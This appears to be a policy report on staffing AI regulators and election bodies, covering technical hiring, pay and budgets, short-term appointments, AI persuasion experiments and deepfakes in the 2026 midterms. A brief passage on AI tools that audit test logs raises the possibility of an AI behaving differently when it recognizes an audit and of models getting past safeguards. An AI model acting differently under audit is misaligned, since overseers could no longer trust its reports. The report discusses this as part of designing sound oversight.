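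The leadership version holds for the testing but not for the whole review. The lead scientist should decide whether the evidence supports the company's claim, and the lawyer should decide whether a false claim broke the law. The manager should not be able to change either conclusion. At the FAA, managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, so the team should report any internal disagreement to the deciding official in writing.

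Most AI regulators don't need a team of PhD-level AI researchers. An authority that checks hiring software for discrimination needs a good statistician and an employment lawyer far more than it needs someone who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its hacking skills.

### Too few researchers to go around

If each of the EU's 27 member states hired one PhD-level researcher, the group would be about three-quarters the size of the AI Office's safety unit, but each researcher would work alone, with nobody to check their tests. Most would rarely see a frontier model.

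The supply of AI PhDs is small, and very few new graduates go into government. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of US graduates in AI-related subjects had grown significantly over a decade, but mainly because more people earned bachelor's and master's degrees. An agency that accepts only applicants with doctorates is therefore recruiting from the group that contributed least to this growth. Many of the graduates are not US citizens, and CAISI has required citizenship for a research scientist post.

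Pooling researchers in a central team would help, because the team could lend them to the transport, health and energy regulators. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) suggested that agencies may need a technical "consult" when they work out how existing law applies to AI. If five companies each released three major models a year and each review took a month, one team would have 15 months of work each year. Two teams could manage, and they would need only six PhD-level researchers between them.

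The drawback of lending is that the central team will sometimes be busy when a smaller agency needs it. The smaller agency also needs someone who can tell when a question requires a specialist, describe the problem properly and understand the reply. That person needs a solid technical education but not a doctorate.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian legislators that bringing government up to AI companies' level of technical competence would be "very difficult" and slow, according to openparliament.ca. Krueger suggested regulating the companies more seriously as a first step. But checking a claim about a model takes far fewer people than building the model, so regulators don't have to match a company's entire research staff, though they do need enough people to check its claims properly.

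### Deference to technologists

Governments can also give technical experts too much influence. Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that US officials had filled AI policy posts with technologists and left out people who understood the economy, the law and the workplaces that AI would affect. Only four of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee had nontechnical backgrounds.

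The best example is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to study whether the government should provide computing power and data to AI researchers. The law required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote 104 pages, with detailed plans for running the service, but spent only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt thinks an economist would have asked whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI, and argues that in most cases it didn't. That is debatable, especially for frontier models, which are very expensive to train, but the task force should have examined the question before designing the service.

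This is a strong argument against letting researchers set AI policy, but a much weaker one against letting them test models. Mittelsteadt also says that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity. The review team keeps testing separate from policymaking, because elected officials still decide how much help a model may give an attacker.

The separation is imperfect because somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, and that choice is partly political. A team of hacking specialists will tend to find hacking risks. Ministers should set the list of risks openly, as the British government did when it told AISI to concentrate on security and leave out bias. People can then object to the choice and vote against the government that made it, which they couldn't do if a lead scientist had made it by deciding which tests to build.

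Lawyers and managers may also defer to the scientists because the subject is difficult. One remedy is to make the lead scientist explain the finding to the rest of the team before signing it. If the lawyer and the power engineer can't follow the explanation, a judge probably won't either.

### Will technical staff take the industry's side?

A PhD-level researcher may have studied with the people who now run AI companies, and may hope to work for one of those companies. Such ties can lead to what von Knebel calls "cultural" capture. The standard could make this worse if an agency interprets "equivalent research experience" as experience training frontier models, because nearly every candidate would then come from the few companies that train them.

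The evidence from AISI suggests otherwise. It has recruited from AI companies, yet many of its staff favor more government intervention, and its directors wrote bluntly about the industry in their letter to the prime minister. But people who leave an AI company for a government safety institute are not typical of the industry. An agency with a less idealistic mission might attract people who care more about their next job.

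Researchers can also be biased without favoring the companies. Someone who has spent years on the risk of losing control of AI may give it too much weight compared with fraud or discrimination. Anyone who knows the field well will have opinions, so an agency can hire people who are likely to disagree rather than look for someone neutral. One of the team's three researchers could come from a frontier company, another from a university and the third from a different science. Doctorates help here because universities are one of the few places outside the companies where people learn to do AI research.

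Having more than one researcher also makes excessive deference less likely. Colleagues might defer to a ministry's only AI scientist on everything, because they could not tell that person's technical judgments from personal opinions.

### AI systems as expert staff

AI systems can now do much of the work in the team's job descriptions. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, which measures AI abilities, that the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled, largely because AI now does more of the development work. A system that can help build a frontier model can also help test one by writing test software, running thousands of attempts overnight and reading every log, which no team of ten people could do.

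Regulators have used simpler tools for years. ACUS (2024), the federal body that studies how agencies work, described how the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading. Caputo (2026) writes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that US agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, 445 of them "high-impact". Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* describes a hypothetical in which NIST uses AI to test new systems quickly.

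This weakens the case for a large technical staff. AI could take over much of the coding and routine reading, so the same review might need six people instead of ten. But some evidence supports keeping human researchers. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared AI systems with 13 faculty members and 60 doctoral students, and found that people and machines were good at different things. This evidence is limited because 54 of the 60 students were not experts in the topic, and because the study concerned building theories, while a regulator spends more time looking for flaws in a company's claims.

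The harder problem is who would check the AI's work. Suppose the regulator gives an AI system 10,000 logs from the power-grid test and asks it to flag every case in which the model got past a safeguard. It flags 40. To look for missed cases, a staff member reads a random sample of 300 of the 9,960 logs it cleared and finds no breaches. The share of cleared logs that contain a breach is then probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But 1% of 9,960 is about 100, so the AI could have missed more than twice as many breaches as it found.

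The staff could also hide known breaches in the logs and count how many the AI catches. They could give the logs to a second AI system from another company, although two systems trained on similar data may miss the same things. Each method needs someone who can design a fair check and recognize a breach, as the team's evaluation scientist can.

Such checks may fail if the AI behaves differently when it recognizes an audit. The regulator's AI may also come from the company under review or one of its competitors. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A regulator that used those models to verify others would have the same difficulty, probably with fewer staff.

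Caputo is more hopeful, and argues that AI could make government more capable and easier to oversee. Under Caputo's proposal, agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, its version and how they tested it. A major update to the system could require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools properly, instead of deferring to expertise as such. These sensible rules would let a judge see which version of a system had read the logs. But an agency could not carry out the audit without people who understand AI evaluation, so it would still need experts, though to check the work instead of doing it.

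The review team could therefore probably do without its machine learning engineer sooner than its evaluation scientist. It would still need a person to sign the finding and answer for any mistake, and that person would have to know how the AI reached its result for the signature to mean much.

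## Pay, hiring rules and short-term appointments

A government hiring a team to review frontier AI has to compete with some of the highest-paying employers in the world. Agencies also lose candidates because they hire slowly, require security clearances, lack computing power or cannot promise that the job will still exist in two years.

### What comparable jobs pay

| Employer | Job | Advertised pay per year |
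|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical researcher, all levels | £65,000–£145,000 |
| CAISI | Member of technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 |
| EU AI Office | Technology specialist | About €53,000–€60,000 (estimate) |
| EU AI Office | Lead scientific adviser | About €162,000–€180,000 (2024) |
| OpenAI | Safety researcher | $295,000–$445,000 |

OpenAI's salary range comes from a May 2026 advertisement for someone to study the risks of self-improving AI, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The lowest salary in that range is almost $98,000 above the highest in the CAISI notice, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), and well above AISI's maximum. Staff at frontier companies often receive shares as well.

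The European figures are the least certain. DG CONNECT (2026), the Commission department that contains the AI Office, is recruiting technology specialists at contract grade FG IV. Europol's *Senior Agent* notice listed pay of €4,449 to €5,034 a month for a software developer at the same grade in The Hague. Pay in Brussels may differ, and EU staff pay an EU income tax instead of the national one, so comparisons with British or American salaries are rough. The figure for the adviser's pay comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

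The AI Office has attracted some experts despite modest pay. Its safety unit hired people from Oxford, Google and AISI, and the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer. But the 40 or so posts planned for 2027 also include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the new staff will be technical.

### The technical talent allowance

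The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not pay £145,000 on the normal civil service scale, so it pays technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that the allowance is ordinary pay, which employees can spend as they like. At the most senior of the five advertised levels, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605, bringing the total to £145,000. At the most junior level, the allowance raises a base of £39,850 to between £65,000 and £75,000.

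The allowance doesn't count toward the pension, so the government contributes 28.97% of the base salary only, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

The totals have not risen since at least April 2025, when Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* listed the same ranges. The top level then had a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. AISI has since raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. This has slightly improved a senior researcher's pension, but inflation has reduced the value of the salary on offer while AI companies have been competing harder for the same people.

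The allowance also produces some odd results. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised the job of AISI's director at £100,000, less than the institute pays technical staff at its third level. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advertised a £44,620 job working on senior pay, the allowance and retention, which it called top priorities for AISI's director and chief technical officer.

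The AI Security Institute has lost senior scientists as well. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director, and in October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in a research director post. Pay may not have been a factor in either departure.

### Slow hiring

Top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces the rule that British civil service jobs should go to the winner of a fair and open competition. It can make exceptions, and AISI asked for some in 2024.

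The commission normally considers exceptions one at a time. For AISI it tried "class approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of posts without a full competition, within agreed limits on the type of role and how it assessed candidates. AISI still had to hold technical and behavioral interviews and report on its hiring. The commission then let it make more such appointments and extended the method to other organizations. AISI probably still takes longer than a week to fill some jobs, since applicants for its biology post face a take-home exercise and four interviews.

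The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that US agencies often lack money for tests of technical skill and recruiters who understand technical work. Job titles can also put people off. Michael Boyce, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, said many AI specialists don't know what an "IT specialist" is, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*. CAISI was still using the "IT specialist" title in December 2025, when NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* invited AI research scientists to apply.

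The AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that month, would create specialist recruiting teams in agencies and let agencies share skills test results, according to FedScoop's *New bill aims to narrow AI hiring gap between government and industry*. Shared results would help a small regulator with nobody able to mark a technical exercise.

### Security clearance and computing power

A clearance requirement can rule out a candidate whom the agency could otherwise afford and hire quickly. Some roles at AISI require Developed Vetting, Britain's most demanding common clearance, which usually requires about ten years of UK residence. CAISI has advertised a cyber post that required a current top-secret clearance, so it could consider only people who had already worked with classified information.

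Some of these rules are unavoidable, because testers may handle an unreleased model or classified intelligence about an attack. But an agency can require clearances only for the jobs that need them, as AISI does, and let new staff work on public models while they wait for clearance.

Candidates care about computing power because without it they can't run many of the experiments that interest them. OpenAI planned to have an automated "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips by September 2026, and no testing institute could offer anything similar. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and AISI promises recruits "ample compute".

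AISI also promises access to several companies' models before release. OpenAI can't offer its employees the same access, because its rivals don't share their unreleased models with it. This access may be one of the best reasons for a researcher to choose government, but it depends on companies continuing to provide the models.

### US hiring tools

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a government-wide "AI talent surge", which relied on several special hiring rules.

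**Direct-hire authority** lets an agency choose any qualified applicant without rating and ranking everyone who applies or giving preference to military veterans. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, authorized it for AI posts in several occupations. By April 2024, about 30% of AI-related job announcements used it, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security was using it to recruit 50 people for its AI Corps. NIST has also used it at CAISI, but there is no public total of people hired this way.

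OPM also let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years for critical AI work and adjust the usual qualifications.

**Special pay rates** let the government pay more than the standard scale in occupations where it struggles to recruit. Agencies can also offer bonuses to recruit or keep particular people. The Partnership for Public Service would replace the whole federal pay system, which was designed in the 1940s for clerical work, with one based on market pay for each occupation. NIST already has its own pay system, but CAISI's top salary appears to be at the general federal ceiling, so a special rate would probably help junior staff more than senior researchers. There is no separate count of people who joined because of these rates.

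**Exchange programs** bring in people who keep their jobs elsewhere. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can temporarily lend a professor to a federal agency. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI also uses guest researchers and works with nonprofits, but neither ExecutiveGov nor NIST gave a number. The best recent figure for company exchanges comes from the Tech Force, a new federal recruitment program. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* reported that in May 2026 the program's first manager on loan from industry was about to start and more than 15 others were in the pipeline.

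House Republicans introduced the BRIDGE AI Act, sponsored by Representative Vince Fong of California, in November 2026. The bill would add another exchange through a pilot program at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA would bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centers, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov.

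This could suit CISA, because the national laboratories don't sell AI models and employ many people who already hold clearances. Specialists from AI companies would know more about the newest systems but might have to give CISA advice that affects their employer. Like H.R. 9363, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it.

### The talent surge and the 2025 cuts

The surge attracted plenty of applicants and had produced at least 172 hires by the end of March 2024. Agencies recruited more than 150 of them themselves. Another 21 were Presidential Innovation Fellows, who are senior technologists on one-year appointments, and one joined the US Digital Service. The total later passed 200. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed 350 beyond that.

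The surge was meant to build the government's capacity to regulate AI, help it use AI, and support research. The AI Corps, for instance, was meant to help with air travel, border security and investigations of child abuse. So the surge did not give the government 200 people who could test a frontier model.

The Trump administration cut the federal workforce. By June 2026 nearly 20,000 IT workers had left, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hiring, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The administration closed 18F, a technology team that worked for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. Nearly every member of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service resigned in April 2025.

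There is no public count of how many of the surge's roughly 200 hires kept their jobs. They were at greater risk of being fired than most federal employees, because new recruits are usually on probation and the administration fired many probationary employees. Some fellows from that period still seem to have finished their terms. The US Digital Corps, which offers two-year fellowships to early-career technologists, had planned to hire 80 people in 2024. Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that its largest class so far graduated in July 2026. That class would have started around the summer of 2024.

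The cuts damaged job security, one of government's few advantages as an employer, which partly makes up for lower salaries. CAISI's recent terms don't restore much of it. A recruit may have to serve a trial year, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The White House removed CAISI's director after four days, so a researcher could reasonably wonder how an official would interpret that phrase.

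### The US Tech Force

The administration announced the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly young, for two years in government. OPM screens applicants and puts those who pass on a shared list, and agencies can hire from the list without repeating the whole process. By mid-April 2026, OPM had sent agencies just over 700 names, including 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

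Getting recruits into their jobs took much longer. Agencies had hired about 200 by May, but only about 10 had started. Around 60 were at work in June and about 500 by November 17, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was "going really well". The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed delays on lengthy onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote a post saying that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and he spent time on administrative leave because of it.

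Kupor plans to expand the program with separate recruitment for individual departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). OPM has also told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans, and it wants at least 33% of external hires across government to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

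Five hundred recruits in under a year is more than the talent surge brought in during its first five months, but it is only about 3% of the net loss of IT workers. The Tech Force has so far done little for AI oversight. The housing department, for example, wants its recruits to modernize old systems. A few good data scientists might move on to regulatory work, but a young engineer who has spent two years repairing a benefits website would still need training to judge a frontier safety report.

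### How many specialists a budget can pay for

CAISI's $10 million a year pays for far fewer specialists than the $20 million in H.R. 9363 or the $100 million that the bill's sponsor has in mind. The exact numbers depend on four assumptions, which are illustrative and don't come from CAISI's accounts:

- Computing and outside testing take 30% of the budget.
- The average salary is $160,000, about the middle of CAISI's range.
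- Benefits add 35% to the salary. Offices, equipment, security and travel add 25% to the resulting figure, so each employee costs $270,000.
- One employee in five is a manager, lawyer or administrator, and costs the same as a specialist.

With $10 million, the center would have $7 million left after paying for computing, enough to pay for about 26 people, including 21 specialists. As a rough check, AISI's budget of £66 million for about 250 staff is £264,000 per employee, which is in the same range as the center's total spending per employee.

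The table also shows what happens if computing takes 60% of the money, or if the center pays its specialists $370,000, the middle of OpenAI's range.

| Yearly budget | Specialists, on the basic assumptions | If computing takes 60% | If specialists earn $370,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| $20 million | 41 | 24 | 20 |
| $100 million | 207 | 119 | 101 |

Two ten-person review teams could cover 15 major models a year and would need 14 technical specialists in total. On the basic assumptions, a center with $10 million could just about staff both teams, with seven specialists left to write guidance, test Chinese models and develop new methods. If computing took 60% of the budget, the center couldn't staff both teams.

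The 60% figure is more realistic for a small center than for a large one, because a thorough test of a model needs the same amount of computing whether the center employs 20 people or 200. Doubling a small budget can therefore more than double the number of specialists. If computing cost a fixed $6 million, for instance, a budget of $10 million would support 12 specialists and $20 million would support 41. Computing's share of the budget will probably rise as AI systems take over more of the testing and reduce the labor needed.

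With $100 million, CAISI could match OpenAI's pay and still have about as many technical staff as AISI, if Congress also lifted the limit on salaries. It probably wouldn't need to match OpenAI's pay for everyone, because some people will take a lower salary for the mission or the access to models. The money might therefore be better spent on very high salaries for a few people CAISI can't otherwise hire.

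### Two years or a career

Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that testers could easily earn more in the private sector and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. A researcher who would never spend a whole career on a government salary might accept one for two years. Someone who has just left a frontier AI company also knows current training methods, which a civil servant hired five years ago may not.

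Kupor claims more broadly that young people don't think in terms of 40-year careers and don't find stability the most compelling reason to join. The evidence is less clear than he suggests. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work* cites a Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 people from the two youngest working generations, in which stability was among the top three career goals and 14% put it first. Representative Steny Hoyer told Kupor that the administration had itself undermined stability "very, very substantially". Short terms may be the best offer the government can credibly make after the cuts, whether or not candidates prefer them.

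Short-term appointments cause constant turnover. If all 21 specialists at a $10 million center served two years, one would leave about every five weeks. If each spent the first three months learning the center's tests and the last three handing over work and looking for a job, the center would get 18 months of full work from a two-year appointment. That is 75% of the time it paid for, compared with 88% for a four-year appointment. AISI spent five months building one simulated network, so a tester on a two-year term might build one and leave before anyone had used it on more than a few models.

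Short terms are an even worse fit for enforcement. A company can appeal a fine for years, so the agency may have to defend a test after its designer has left to work for that company or a competitor.

They also bring financial conflicts of interest. Managers whom companies lend to the Tech Force take unpaid leave but keep their unvested shares. The Justice Department has approved this arrangement, which does little harm if a manager is fixing the housing department's software. But a manager reviewing an AI model could gain or lose a great deal from the result. CAISI requires new staff to file a financial disclosure within 30 days and every year afterwards. These disclosures should reveal such conflicts, but somebody still has to reassign the work.

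Mixing short and long appointments would avoid much of this. Permanent staff could maintain the tests, keep the records and sign the findings that might end up in court, while people on two-year terms brought in new methods and challenged old ones. Short appointments can also be extended or made permanent. The US DOGE Service usually lets recruits on two-year terms renew for two more, and the US Digital Corps designed its fellowship to lead to a permanent federal job. CAISI's Frontier Assessment notice allowed extensions of up to four years without a new competition, which is long enough for a researcher to build a test, fix its faults and teach a successor to use it.

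## Technical staff in election bodies

Election bodies are public agencies that run elections, police campaign finance, certify voting equipment or protect elections from attack. In the United States, different agencies do these jobs. A tester on a four-year contract still needs an agency that can act on the test results, and two of the US agencies have too few commissioners to make some of their most important decisions.

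The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law. It publishes what campaigns raise and spend and can fine those that break the rules, but it does not run polling places or count ballots, as Silverman explains in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt* (2026). The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) writes standards for voting equipment, certifies machines that meet them, distributes federal grants and trains local officials. Congress created it after the troubled 2000 elections and gave it almost no power to make rules for the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026).

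CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helps states defend their election systems against hackers. State and local offices run the elections. In Maryland, a state board supervises local boards, which process voter registrations, staff polling places, handle absentee ballots and certify local results, according to a budget document from the Maryland General Assembly.

| Body | Staff and money | What it could do in late 2026 |
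|---|---|---|
| FEC | 255 employees, $80.9 million a year | Publish campaign reports and accept complaints, but not investigate, fine or make rules |
| EAC | 68 posts, $23.9 million a year, plus $45 million in grants for states | Certify equipment and train officials, but not change its standards |
| CISA | About 3,400 employees in early 2025, since cut by about a third | Help states that ask, though it offered almost no election help until mid-September |
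| State and local offices | Varies widely | Run elections under state law |

### Two commissions short of commissioners

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats, and four commissioners must agree before it can take most important actions. It has had fewer than four commissioners since May 1, 2025, and the two who remain are both Democrats. Its unresolved enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). In 95 cases, the FEC is approaching a five-year limit on seeking civil penalties in court, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*.

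Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but by October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. In November, former Republican commissioners urged the Senate's Republican leader to confirm them and warned that Democrats could block them "indefinitely", as Greenwood reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026). Democrats will control the Senate from January. If the Senate confirmed both nominees, the commission would have only four members, so any one member could block an action.

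Pay is also a problem. Congress has frozen commissioners' salaries at $158,500, less than many of their staff earn, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). CAISI's top advertised salary for technical staff is almost $39,000 higher.

The EAC has no commissioners. One of its four resigned in April 2026. On July 9, Trump fired two and let the remaining one resign, as Huseman reported in *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency* (2026). The White House cited the Supreme Court's June decision in *Slaughter* and said the president could remove people who might not be "totally aligned" with the task of securing elections.

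The EAC's staff have nevertheless kept much of its work going. In September, after nearly two years of review, they certified a voting machine from VotingWorks, the first with open-source software (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). Ben Hovland, one of the fired commissioners, credits a largely intact staff and procedures that the commissioners had prepared for such a situation. On April 29, ten weeks before they lost their jobs, the commissioners voted to give the executive director and general counsel new four-year terms and to update the succession plan, according to a certificate from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026).

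### The AI problems and the skills they require

| Problem | Who has to deal with it | Most useful skills |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated audio and video | State and local offices, and the FEC if a campaign pays for it | Checking sources, correcting falsehoods quickly, some forensic analysis |
| Automated persuasion | The FEC, and state officials if it spreads false voting information | Running experiments, tracing accounts and payments |
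| AI-assisted attacks on voter databases | State and local offices, with help from CISA | Security engineering, restoring lost data |
| AI-found flaws in voting equipment | The EAC, states and manufacturers | Reproducing flaws, testing repairs, knowledge of voting machines |

If a county clerk gets a call in the voice of the state's chief election official ordering the clerk to close a polling place, the clerk should hang up and call the official back on a known number. This requires no knowledge of AI. Software that detects fakes is harder to use well. If a state checks 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, with software that classifies 95% of both kinds correctly, it will catch 19 fakes but also flag 49 genuine clips. Nearly three-quarters of the software's warnings will be wrong, so the state needs someone who understands error rates to interpret them before it publicly calls a recording fake.

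Chatbots are not a reliable way to detect deepfakes. Ahmed reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) that the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. The chatbots did consistently push back against election conspiracy theories.

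An attacker could use AI to write a convincing email that steals a clerk's password, then delete voters from a registration database. The deletions could cause long lines and leave people with provisional ballots, which officials count only after confirming the voter's eligibility, but they would not change votes already cast. A security engineer can limit who may edit the database, notice an unusual burst of changes and restore a clean copy. The same measures can protect electronic poll books, which poll workers use to check voters in. Systems like these often connect to public networks and are increasingly vulnerable, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Report* (2026).

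Flaws in voting machines require more specialized knowledge. The EAC helps local officials check their machines with a hash, a short code computed from the software. Changing the software almost certainly changes the hash, so the check can reveal tampering, but not a flaw already in the certified version. If someone used AI to find such a flaw, an expert would have to reproduce it, work out whether an attacker needed physical access to the machine, and test that a repair worked without breaking anything else. The EAC would then have to approve the change. It approved 27 engineering changes to voting systems in fiscal 2025, so its staff know this work, but they may have to do it much faster if AI uncovers several flaws in the month before an election.

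### Experiments on AI persuasion

AISI has produced some of the best evidence on whether AI can change political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. Comparison groups had no persuasive conversation.

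The models changed people's views, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. Extra training aimed at persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models packed their replies with information, but a check of 466,769 of the models' claims showed that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

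These are large, careful experiments, but participants were paid to hold the conversations. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and rival campaigns would be trying to persuade the same voters. The results therefore show what AI can do once it has someone's attention, and getting that attention is usually the hard part in politics.

Someone on staff who understood this 77,000-person experiment could advise state election officials to worry less about personal targeting and more about chatbots that give voters large amounts of false information. No state election office could run an experiment this large, but none needs to repeat it. The advice would be useful in the United States, where at least 38% of likely voters have received information about candidates or voting from AI search summaries, according to a survey that CBS News cited.

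### The 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, sponsors spent at least $187 million on political ads made partly or wholly with AI, according to Wesleyan Media Project estimates reported in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). This was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, as Deck noted in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). It was still under 2% of the $11.6 billion an ad-tracking firm had projected for all political advertising.

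The project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff look for AI visuals. Its count rose from 33 ads in May to 164 in early September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and to 220 by October 11. These counts are too low because skillful AI work is hard to spot. Only 27% of the 220 ads carried an AI disclaimer, and no general federal law requires one, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

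More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for a Michigan Senate seat, plotting inside a Trojan horse. In Texas, Ken Paxton won the Republican Senate primary after an ad supporting him showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat. He then lost the general election despite deepfake ads attacking James Talarico. Strategists from both parties told NPR, whose story KPBS carried, that the ads were neither pivotal nor memorable.

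The losses are weak evidence that AI ads don't work. Nobody randomly assigned voters to see the ads, and candidates who were already behind may have been more willing to try an unusual tactic. One Republican strategist expects future ads to target individuals based on their online behavior and to become more effective. AISI's results give some reason to doubt that targeting will make ads much more effective, although its experiments tested conversations rather than ads.

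Foreign operators used AI as well. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, attributed to seven invented reporters, in outlets around the world. The company could see how the operators were using ChatGPT, which an election office could not have seen, however good its staff.

On October 26, eight days before the vote, the FEC took its electronic filing system offline after reported hacking attempts. For two days, campaigns could not electronically file the rapid spending reports required in the final days of a race. There is no public evidence that the hackers used AI. But auditors had found in 2025 that the FEC's security was inadequate, partly because some of its systems were too old to patch promptly. Whether or not those systems were involved in the attack, the FEC needs engineers to replace them more urgently than it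 needs an expert on language models.

Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 shows why fast communication matters. Days beforehand, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission, Meta removed the video, and she won with about 63% of the vote. It was easy to establish that the video was fake, since Connolly knew she had not withdrawn. Officials mainly needed to know whom to call at Meta and how to reach voters who had seen the video. A fake of a candidate's private remarks would have been much harder to disprove.

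### An AI researcher at a commission without a quorum

Suppose the FEC hires an AI researcher who easily meets the PhD-level standard. In the first month, the researcher finds 40,000 automated accounts arguing for a Senate candidate and traces them to a company that appears in none of the campaign's spending reports. This could be an illegal undisclosed expense, which the FEC exists to police.

The researcher could explain the evidence to the two commissioners and save the public posts before anyone deleted them. FEC staff still review campaign reports and notify candidates of possible violations, so they could ask the campaign about the missing expense. The researcher could also build tools to search for similar gaps in the roughly 500 million transactions reported in an election cycle. These tools would help the FEC, whose staff has shrunk from 356 to 255 since 2010 while the money it tracks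 has grown from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion.

But the FEC could not open an investigation, so it could not compel the company to hand over its payment records or the logs of its AI system. It also could not impose a fine or write a rule about automated accounts, and a complaint about the accounts would join the 307 other cases.

In July 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the FEC and two departments to press AI companies about chatbots that might give voters false information. Commissioner Shana Broussard replied that the FEC "cannot proceed". The commission lacked a quorum, so she could not speak for the agency. A researcher on its staff could have tested the chatbots, but the commission could not have adopted the findings or acted on them. The Brennan Center, which has no legal power, tested chatbots and published the results.

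Two more commissioners would let the FEC investigate the 40,000 accounts. But without a specialist, they would have to rely on a contractor or the company's own explanation to tell whether the accounts were really automated. The commission therefore needs both the commissioners and a specialist. Hiring a specialist can't make up for the missing votes, and neither could a new AI law that depended on the same commission to enforce it.

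Even with six commissioners and a dozen researchers, the FEC could not have removed most of the midterm ads, because the law it enforces is mainly about money. Federal law forbids campaigns from fraudulently posing as their opponents, and in 2024 the FEC said this ban applies whether or not they use AI. But it would probably not cover the Trojan horse ad, which nobody could mistake for El-Sayed's own.

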